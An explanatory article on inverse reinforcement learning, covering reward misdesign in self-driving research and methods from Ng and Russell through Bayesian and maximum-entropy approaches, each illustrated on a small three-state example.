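# Learning reward functions from expert examples: inverse reinforcement learning, goal pairs and the limits of inferring what people want

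## What learning a reward from an expert involves

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or to each action taken in it, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm is given the behaviour, usually that of a person who is good at the task, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

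Control engineers have worked on a closely related problem, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s. Economists work on another, dynamic discrete choice, which estimates the preferences behind decisions that people make over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists have arrived at much the same mathematics. They also describe what they believe to be the largest published application, in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

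### Why hand-written rewards fail

For some tasks the reward is obvious. A chess program can receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Driving is harder to score, although most adults can drive.

Suppose a programmer gives a self-driving car one point for each kilometre of progress and subtracts ten points for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 100-kilometre trip scores 40, which is more than the 0 it would score by staying parked. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes staying parked score higher than that trip, but a car that averages slightly less than one crash per 1,000 kilometres still scores higher than a parked car.

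Published research contains the same mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran this kind of check on nine reward functions from papers on self-driving cars. Seven of the nine scored a trip that ends in a crash above staying safely parked. None demanded safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the most cautious of them, driving would still pay for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

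A reward for driving is hard to write partly because so many things matter. It has to put progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and the effects on everybody outside the car onto a single scale, and anything left out counts for nothing. Designers also tend to reward habits that usually accompany good driving instead of the results they want. Knox and colleagues found this in at least 13 of 19 publications. One publication penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

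In practice people tune the numbers until the car drives acceptably. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had done so. A reward tuned this way may suit one learning algorithm and one set of test roads, but nobody knows how the car will drive elsewhere. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers gave too little attention to reward design and lacked robust measures for telling a good reward from a bad one.

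Engineers who cannot find the right weights can usually still drive. *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* starts from the observation that setting the trade-offs by hand takes careful engineering, while demonstrating a few good trajectories is often much easier. The paper's algorithm infers the trade-offs from the demonstrations.

### The task in symbols

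Most work on the inverse problem describes a task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a car, the state might include the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the actions would be steering, accelerating and braking. Rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, but the formulas are simpler when they depend on the state alone.

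A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects the discounted return

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. The value function is the return to expect from a given starting state under a given policy:

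Vπ(s) = E[G | s₀ = s, actions chosen by π]

The Q-function scores a single action. It is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Qπ(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′), summed over the next states s′

Without the π, V(s) and Q(s, a) denote the same quantities under the best possible policy. Then V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), so an agent that knows Q behaves optimally by taking the action with the largest Q in each state.

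In a small example world, three states, A, B and C, stand in a row from left to right. The agent has two actions, left and right, and each moves it one place. Walls at both ends keep the agent where it is if it goes left in A or right in C. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is 1 for each step spent in C and 0 elsewhere. An expert always goes right.

From C, the expert stays against the wall and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From B, the expert gets nothing now and stands in C one step later, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. From A it is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The Q-values follow from these:

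| State | Value | Q for going right | Q for going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 7.29 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |

Going right has the higher Q in every state, so the expert's policy is optimal. A single wrong move lowers the return most in B, by 1.71, because the agent then reaches C two steps late. In A it lowers the return by only 0.81, because the wall keeps the agent where it is and the agent reaches C just one step late.

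### The inverse problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022), the task is to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reaches it, and a model of the environment.

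All three inputs matter. The model of the environment is needed to infer a goal from a movement. Because going right leads to C, "always right" suggests that the expert wants to be in C. If going right led to A, the same record would suggest that the expert wanted to be in A. The agent's information matters because people act on what they can see, so hitting a pothole hidden under a puddle is not evidence that a driver wanted to hit it. Varying circumstances matter because a driver on an empty road gives no clue to how much delay that driver would accept to keep clear of a cyclist.

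Russell outlined areas for research but proposed no algorithm. He and Andrew Ng published the first ones two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the expert behaves optimally, and had to deal with the problem that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

A learned reward can be used to build a machine that does the expert's job. Russell also had in mind using it to model human and animal behaviour, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). The survey gives the example of a self-driving car merging into a crowded motorway. The car needs to predict what a driver already in the lane will do, and it can base that prediction on preferences for speed and safety learned from recorded traffic.

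### Copying the expert instead

If the aim is only to get the job done, there is a more direct route. Behavioural cloning skips the reward and fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions, in the way that an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. In its usual form it chooses the policy that minimises

−E[log π(a | s)]

averaged over the states and actions in the demonstrations, which makes the expert's actions as probable as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that demonstrations capture things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to hold a wet cup.

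The known weakness of cloning is that errors compound. A policy with an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without one. After an error, the robot may be somewhere the expert never was, so the data contain no example of what to do there, and further errors become more likely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) calls this compounding the classical limit of the method. Copying can also fail when experts differ. If some people pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a policy that averages the two may grasp neither.

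One reason a reward might do better than a policy is that it can be shorter. Ng and Russell held that the reward is the most succinct description of an agent's behaviour. The difference is trivial in the three-state world, but in a row of a thousand states a policy needs a thousand entries, while the reward still only has to mark the last state.

A more important reason to learn the reward is that it can transfer to new conditions. Suppose someone swaps the two controls in the three-state world, so that "right" now moves the agent left. A cloned policy that starts in A pushes against the wall for ever and collects nothing. An agent that has the reward can plan again under the new dynamics, press "left" and collect 8.1 as before. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even slight changes in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward stays the same.

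Experiments have given mixed results on whether inferring the reward works better than copying the expert directly. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 comparison by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which inferring the reward did clearly better when the dynamics changed or the true reward was simple. When the reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed fixed, the extra step mostly added error, and direct copying did better. Later work by the same group found that inference could do better in that case too, provided it had a good representation of the reward and the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how experts behave, a reward learned under one set of dynamics comes with no guarantee under another, even when the two are nearly alike. Transfer looks easy in the swapped-controls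 example because the agent there already has the true reward.

Learning a reward can also let the learner do better than the expert. If an expert starts in A and always goes left into the wall once before heading right, the extra step lowers the value from 8.1 to 7.29. An agent that copies the expert exactly would repeat that step, but one that optimises "1 for each step in C" would not. To infer that reward, though, the learner has to treat the extra step as a mistake and not as something the expert enjoys.

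Robots have made similar gains in practice. HIL-SERL, a system described in the survey *Physical AI*, starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and then practises on a real robot, with its reward coming from a classifier trained to recognise success. Its mean success rate rose to 100 per cent, against 49.7 per cent for imitation. The learned reward does not explain the whole gain, because people kept correcting the robot during practice. The classifier also learned from examples of success and failure, not by inferring an expert's goals. *Physical AI* also cites robomimic, a study of robot manipulation in which human demonstrations were enough to solve tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods it tested could not.

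People can also use an inferred reward without assuming it is correct. The algorithm in Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 paper *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never recover the expert's actual reward. Such a policy is enough for driving a car under the same conditions, but the inferred reward can't be relied on to show what the driver cares about.

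### What the expert has to supply

The most complete data would be the expert's whole policy, meaning the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. In the three-state world, this is a list with three entries. For driving, it would cover every traffic situation, including ones the driver has never met, and no driver could write that down. Ng and Russell's first two algorithms assume that the whole policy is known. Their third uses a finite set of demonstrations, which is more realistic.

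A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as "A, right; B, right; C, right". Sometimes the recordings already exist, as with traffic data from motorway ramps. Otherwise the expert must be able to do the task and must spend time doing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that demonstrating can be a clumsy way to convey what someone wants, because it is much easier to ask for coffee every morning at eight than to make it at eight for several days in a row.

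Instead of demonstrating a task, an expert can compare two trajectories and pick the better one, for instance "A, B, C" over "A, A, A". This takes judgement but not the skill to perform the task, so a passenger who has never learned to drive can still compare two taxi rides. Knox and colleagues note that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently, but that saying which of two is better is sometimes easy. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so learning a complicated reward may take a great many comparisons.

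For a goal pair, the expert instead gives an instruction and a state in which it has been carried out, such as "park beside the blue van" and a photograph of the car parked there. In the three-state world, the pair might be "go to the right-hand end" and the state C. The expert has to recognise the state or set it up, but need not know how to reach it. The learner must find the route itself, and the photograph doesn't show whether the car scraped another car while parking.

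## Finding rewards that make the expert's behaviour optimal

Suppose a learner knows the dynamics of a task and the expert's action in every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell showed that those actions are optimal under exactly the rewards that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. For a small task, a reader can work out these inequalities by hand.

### The condition for optimality

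The reward is a column vector R with one entry for each state. For each action a, row s of the matrix Pₐ contains the probability of each next state after taking a in s. Row s of the matrix P_E contains the same probabilities for the action the expert takes in s.

Under the expert's policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V = R + γP_E V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R

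Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals the sum I + γP_E + γ²P_E² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of times an expert who starts in s visits s′, with later visits discounted. Multiplying the visits to each state by the reward per visit and adding the results gives the value of starting in s.

The policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays. Following the expert from state s earns R(s) plus γ times the value of where the expert's action leads. Taking some other action a once, and following the expert afterwards, earns R(s) plus γ times the value of where a leads. The R(s) cancels because the reward depends on the state alone, which leaves P_E V ≥ Pₐ V in every state. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

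(P_E − Pₐ)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The "≥ 0" applies to each entry of the resulting column, so there is one inequality for each pair of state and alternative action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go through the proof step by step. The proof works in both directions, so a reward satisfies all the inequalities exactly when it makes the expert's policy optimal.

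In the three-state world, let the rewards of A, B and C be x, y and z. The expert always goes right, and the discount factor is 0.9. The inverse matrix is then this table of visits:

| Starting state | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The values are therefore x + 0.9y + 8.1z for A, y + 9z for B and 10z for C. In A, going right leads to B and going left leads back to A, so B must be worth at least as much as A:

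y + 9z ≥ x + 0.9y + 8.1z, or x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z

In C, going right means staying and going left leads to B, so 10z must be at least y + 9z, which simplifies to y ≤ z. The inequality for state B, 10z ≥ x + 0.9y + 8.1z, holds whenever the other two do, so we can infer only two conditions on x, y and z from the expert's complete policy.

Very different rewards pass:

| Reward for (A, B, C) | What the expert wants | x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z | y ≤ z |
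|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Nothing | 0 ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | To be in C | 0 ≤ 0.9 | 0 ≤ 1 |
| (−5, −1, 0) | To get away from A | −5 ≤ −0.1 | −1 ≤ 0 |

An expert who wants to reach C and an expert who fears A walk in the same direction. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the environment, for instance by building a wall between B and C. The expert who fears A would then go from A to B and stay there, while the one who wants to reach C would have no reason to move.

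The zero reward passes for any expert whatever, because an agent that gains nothing from any action can't choose badly. Requiring strict inequalities would exclude it, but both of the other rewards would still pass. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and Arora and Doshi credit them with being the first to notice it. It arises here with a perfect expert, a fully known policy and exact dynamics, so more demonstrations of the same task wouldn't help. (Why behaviour leaves rewards open in general is a larger subject.)

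### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by adding two preferences of their own. They preferred rewards that put the expert's action well ahead of the next-best action, and they preferred small rewards. Both fit into a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P_E − Pₐ)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. The minimum runs over the actions the expert did not take, so the first sum adds up the expert's lead over the runner-up in each state. Without the limit R_max, the programme could make that lead as large as it liked by multiplying every reward by a thousand. The penalty λ is a number that the user sets. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, it tends to leave only a few states with any reward, and raising it makes the result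 simpler.

For the three-state world, the three leads add up to −2x − 1.8y + 3.8z. With R_max = 1, the solution depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty λ | Chosen reward for (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) |

A penalty of 3 recovers "1 for each step in C", and a penalty of 4 brings back the empty reward that the programme was meant to avoid. No penalty produces a reward for getting away from A that leaves C at zero, because reward placed in C widens the expert's lead more than anything else does. Even if the expert's real motive were fear of A, the programme would still give C a positive reward or return the empty one. The choice between "seeks C" and "flees A" therefore comes from the two preferences, not from the data.

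Tasks with continuous states have too many inequalities to write down. Ng and Russell's solution, which Parr summarises in his lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), checks the inequalities only at a sample of states. It builds the reward from features, which are numbers computed from the state, such as a car's speed. These features may be unable to express any reward that makes the expert optimal, so the method penalises a reward for violating an inequality instead of ruling it out.

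When the expert supplies trajectories rather than a policy, the learner has to generate other policies to compare with the expert's behaviour. It starts with one random policy and estimates how much of each feature that policy and the expert collect. A linear programme then finds the feature weights that score the expert as far as possible above the other policies. The learner finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the comparison set and solves the programme again. Parr calls this algorithm "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

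Ng and Russell tested their methods on three small problems, which Shaz-5 describes and repeats with new code in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. In the first, an agent crosses a grid of 25 squares from the bottom left to the top right, and each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. In the second, a car has to reach the top of a hill and loses one point for every step it takes. The learner could build its reward from 26 bell-shaped curves along the car's position. The third is a continuous version of the grid, in which only the top-right corner carries a reward. Shaz-5 recovered a close approximation of the true reward on the first grid, the general shape of the reward for the car, and reasonable solutions on the continuous grid. Both grids reward a single place, and a penalty on the size of rewards favours that kind of answer, so they give little evidence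 of how well the methods work for experts with more complicated aims.

### Matching the expert's features

Four years later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng pursued the easier goal of matching the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's unknown reward.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where each feature lies between 0 and 1. For driving, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit something and another might be 1 when it is in the right-hand lane. The designer supplies the list, and only the weights w are unknown. For any policy π, Abbeel and Ng define its feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average:

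μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | π]

Because the reward is linear, the value of the policy is w·μ(π). If each state of the three-state world has its own feature, the expert who starts in A has feature expectations of (1, 0.9, 8.1), the top row of the table of visits. With weights (0, 0, 1), the value is 8.1.

If a learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's, then its value is close too, whatever the weights are. Suppose the distance between μ(π) and the expert's μ_E is at most ε. Then

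|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second step holds because Abbeel and Ng scale the true weights w so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, which means the length of w is also at most 1. The learner therefore doesn't need to know w, as long as it accumulates the same amount of each feature the expert might care about as the expert does.

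To find such a policy, the learner goes through a loop:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. Stop if t is no greater than ε.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's search for a large lead. Geometrically, it finds the plane that best separates the expert's point from the points of the other policies, so software for support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, can solve it.

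If the first policy in the three-state world is "always left", it stays in A and has feature expectations of (10, 0, 0). The direction from there to the expert's feature expectations gives weights of about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). The best policy for these weights is "always right", which matches the expert exactly, so the loop stops after one round. If the first policy had instead moved back and forth between A and B, the weights would have been (−0.43, −0.39, 0.82), which penalise B instead of slightly rewarding it. Both runs learn the same, correct behaviour, but the weights depend on the arbitrary policy the learner started with.

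When the loop ends with several policies, a person can inspect them and keep a good one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each run. The probabilities are chosen to bring the average as close as possible to μ_E.

A mixture can match the expert on average without behaving like the expert. An expert who bumps into the left-hand wall once before heading right has feature expectations of (1.9, 0.81, 7.29). Starting from "always left", the loop finds "always right" and stops, because a mixture of 90 per cent "always right" and 10 per cent "always left" matches those numbers exactly. If the reward is 1 for each step in C, the mixture earns 7.29 on average, the same as the expert. But in one run out of ten the agent stays in A for ever, which this expert never does.

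Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any mixture into a single policy with the same value. Here, the resulting agent goes right with about 47 per cent probability at each step in A, and always goes right from B and C. They also used an idea from Syed and Schapire's earlier work that can improve on a poor expert. If we know that none of the features is bad, the learner can look for a policy that beats the expert on every feature at once.

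Suppose the two features are being in C and being anywhere but A. "Always right" scores 8.1 and 9 on them, while the expert who hits the wall scores 7.29 and 8.1. Whatever mix of the two the expert cares about, "always right" is better by at least 0.81. The improvement comes from what the designer told the learner about the features. Syed and colleagues also solved the whole problem as one linear programme, which cut the running time in their experiments by up to a factor of a hundred.

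### How much data the guarantee needs

Abbeel and Ng prove that their loop always ends. While the expert's point is still more than ε away, each round shrinks the distance by at least a fixed proportion, and the number of rounds grows roughly as k log k. They also work out how many demonstrations are enough to estimate μ_E. To come within ε of the expert's value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

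m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, so a task can have millions of states as long as a few features describe what matters. The formula still gives a large number of demonstrations, about 77,000 for 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerated loss of 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state.

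Far fewer demonstrations were enough in practice. Abbeel and Ng first used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, with rewards in a few blocks chosen at random. Their learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in every state it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more. Two others, which used a single rule for each block, never matched the expert's performance. The comparison favoured Abbeel and Ng's learner, because it knew the dynamics exactly and its features fitted the true reward.

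For the second test, one of the two authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled along a motorway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. The 15 features recorded its lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the loop, the researchers picked a policy by inspection. It reproduced the character of the driving in all five cases, including the dangerous ones. This table gives the frequency of collisions and the weight that the algorithm put on them:

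| Driving style | Collisions, human driver | Collisions, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
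| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

In the last two styles the human driver hit cars equally often, on purpose in one and out of indifference in the other, so a count of collisions could not have separated them. The learned weight on collisions was 0.108 when the driver was aiming at cars and almost zero when the driver simply stayed in lane.

Other weights match the expert's preferences less closely. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the algorithm gave the two lanes nearly equal weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. Abbeel and Ng note that the weights generally make sense but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

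### Margins that grow with the mistake

Matching feature totals works when the learner will face the same task as the expert. But a robot that plans routes across country has to handle new maps, with different roads, trees and buildings, where nobody has demonstrated a route. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned a single set of weights from routes on several maps, so that an ordinary route planner could use those weights on new maps.

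Their method also asks the expert's route to beat its rivals by a margin, but the margin depends on how bad the rival is. They first choose a loss L(path), for example the number of squares on a path that the expert did not visit. The weights then have to satisfy

w·f(expert's path) + ζ ≥ w·f(path) + L(path) for every possible path

where f adds up the features along a path. A detour through three wrong squares must score at least 3 points below the expert's route, and one through forty must score at least 40 below. The slack ζ allows violations at a price, and the algorithm minimises that price together with the size of the weights. If all the weights are zero, the slack has to cover the loss of the worst possible path, so the empty reward becomes expensive.

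There are far too many paths to check one by one, so Ratliff and colleagues add the loss to the current reward and run a fast planner on the result. The added loss raises the reward of squares that the expert avoided, so the planner returns the path that violates its inequality the most. The algorithm compares the features along this path with those along the expert's, shifts the weights to favour the expert's path and repeats.

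In one test, the researchers trained the planner on a single example route drawn on a satellite image. From a route that followed a road, the planner learned to keep to roads in a different part of the image. From one that kept under cover, it learned to stay under cover among trees. In a second test, which used laser measurements from a helicopter, the planner learned to avoid buildings and grass and to use roads.

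Ratliff and colleagues compared this with a classifier that predicted the expert's next step from the local terrain. The classifier was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were still poor because a few wrong steps can spoil a route. The researchers also had a person label regions as low, medium or high cost. These labels looked sensible on the map but led to clearly worse routes than the learned weights did. The researchers aimed to imitate the expert's routes. They do not claim to have found what the expert wanted, and their method does not assume that a true reward exists.

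Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds for an imperfect expert, but only for a policy about as good as that expert's. According to Rawat and Rust, Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that using a margin treats the demonstration as clearly better than every alternative, even though real demonstrations are noisy and features always leave out some of what the expert cared about.

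In the three-state world, a single mistake can rule out the true reward. Suppose the expert wants to be in C and, out of ten times in A, goes right nine times and left once by accident. If both actions have to be optimal, then A and B must be worth the same, and the condition x ≤ 0.1y + 0.9z becomes x = 0.1y + 0.9z. The true reward (0, 0, 1) doesn't satisfy this, but (0.9, 0, 1) does, and under that reward the expert likes A almost as much as C. Slack can absorb the mistake, but a margin method cannot represent that going right is better and that the expert usually does it. That requires a model in which the expert chooses good actions more often than bad ones.

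## Treating the expert as noisily rational

A learner that assumes a perfect expert gives every slip a probability of zero. In the three-state world, a single slip in A ruled out the true reward. If the expert also slips once in C, the only reward functions left give every state the same reward, so the expert would have no reason to prefer one state over another.

Economists ran into the same problem with data on people. As Rawat and Rust explain, the best policy in a Markov decision process almost always picks a single action in each state, but people in the same recorded state often choose differently, which a model that allows only the best action can't explain.

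### The softmax rule

The usual repair is to let every action happen, but to make an action rarer the more it costs the expert:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

Researchers call this the softmax rule, and an expert who follows it Boltzmann-rational. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert picks at random, and as β grows the expert comes closer and closer to perfection. In B, going right is worth 9 and going left 7.29, so at β = 1 the odds of going right are exp(1.71), or about 5.5 to 1. This table gives the chance of going right in each state:

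| State | Cost of going left | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 50% | 69% | 98.3% |
| B | 1.71 | 50% | 85% | 99.98% |
| C | 0.9 | 50% | 71% | 98.9% |

The formula depends only on the product of β and Q. If each step in C earned 2 instead of 1, the values in B would be 18 and 14.58, and an expert with β = 0.5 would again go right 85 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether an expert cares twice as much or is twice as careful. Researchers often set β to 1, and a large inferred reward may then reflect either a strong preference or careful choices.

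### A probability for every reward

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing how probable each reward is instead of choosing one. The method starts from a prior P(R), which expresses what the learner believes about the reward before seeing any data. The likelihood is the probability of the expert's recorded actions under a given reward, and the softmax rule supplies it. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

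P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(βQ(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′; R))

The product runs over all recorded state-action pairs, and Q(s, a; R) is the value of taking action a in state s if R is the true reward.

Suppose the learner considers three rewards equally likely at first and takes β to be 1. It then sees ten choices in A, nine right and one left, followed by ten choices in C, eight right and two left:

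| Reward for (A, B, C) | Before any data | After ten choices in A | After ten more in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), wants to be in C | 33% | 44% | 81% |
| (−1, 0, 0), wants to avoid A | 33% | 52% | 17% |
| (0, 0, 0), wants nothing | 33% | 4% | 1% |

The expert's choices in A almost rule out an expert who wants nothing, but barely distinguish the other two rewards. The choices in C do distinguish them, because an expert who only wants to avoid A loses nothing by stepping back to B and would do so half the time. With a perfect expert, always moving right fitted all three rewards, but here the frequency of the slips helps to tell them apart.

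After the first ten choices, a single best guess would have been "wants to avoid A", without showing how close the candidates' probabilities were. The posterior shows that the expert's goal is still uncertain, and comparing the candidates shows that observing the expert at C would help distinguish them. The posterior also helps with choosing a policy, because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Under fixed dynamics, the policy with the highest expected value is therefore the one that is optimal for the average reward. In the example, that average is about (−0.17, 0, 0.81), and the best policy is to go right. However, the posterior probabilities depend on the prior and on β, and a reward that the prior leaves out can never gain any probability.

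Realistic tasks have infinitely many possible rewards, so no table can list them. Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler starts at some reward, proposes a small random change and compares the posterior probabilities before and after. It always accepts a change to a more probable reward. If the new reward is only a third as probable, it accepts the change one time in three. In the long run, the sampler visits each region of rewards in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

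Computing the likelihood is the slow part, because each proposed reward has its own Q-values and the sampler has to solve a planning problem at every step, perhaps thousands of times. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that Bayesian methods had worked only in fairly simple settings, like small tasks with discrete states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by proposing Q-values and calculating the reward from them, which takes a subtraction instead of a search for the best policy. It introduced the first sampler of this kind for continuous states.

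### Spreading probability over whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to applying the softmax rule one action at a time. Suppose there are three equally good routes to a destination. At the first junction, one route takes its own road, while the other two share a road and split later. Both roads lead to equally good routes, so the rule gives each road a probability of 50 per cent. The first route therefore gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each, even though all three are equally good.

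Their own method assigns probabilities to whole paths. It keeps Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner collect as much of each feature as the expert does on average, and adds a rule for choosing among the many ways of doing so. Without such a rule, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, point out, a model could match a driver's monthly interstate mileage by driving in circles on a single trip. The method instead picks the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow:

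maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f_E and Σ P(ζ) = 1

Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) holds the feature totals along it, and f_E is the expert's average. Attaching a multiplier θ to each feature constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives log P(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) + a constant, and therefore

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where Z adds up the numerator over all paths. The multipliers enter as a device for enforcing the constraints, but they do the job of reward weights. Equally good paths are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as likely.

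Finding θ comes down to maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient, the direction in which to change the weights, is the expert's feature counts minus the model's:

f_E − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

If the expert uses the interstate more than the model predicts, the learner raises the weight on interstates. When the expert's counts match the model's, the gradient is zero and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

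A large task has too many paths to list, so the algorithm computes the model's counts in two passes. Suppose an agent starts in B, makes two moves and receives a reward of θ each time it lands in C. The learner tries θ = 1.

1. The backward pass starts from the end. With one move left, an agent in C can land in C again, with weight 2.72, or in B, with weight 1, for a total of 3.72. An agent in A can't reach C in one move, so its total is 2. At the start, going right therefore has weight 2.72 × 3.72 ≈ 10.11 and going left has weight 2, and the agent goes right with probability 10.11/12.11 = 0.835.
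2. The forward pass follows these probabilities from the start. The agent is in C with probability 0.835 after one move. It stays there with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.731, so it is in C with probability 0.610 after two. That makes 1.445 visits on average.

If the expert averages 1.7 visits, the gradient is 0.255 and the learner raises θ. The two match at about θ = 1.55.

### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

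For tasks with random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiplied each path's weight by the probabilities of the transitions along it. They presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. When randomness has a large effect, the approximation assigns too much probability to risky actions.

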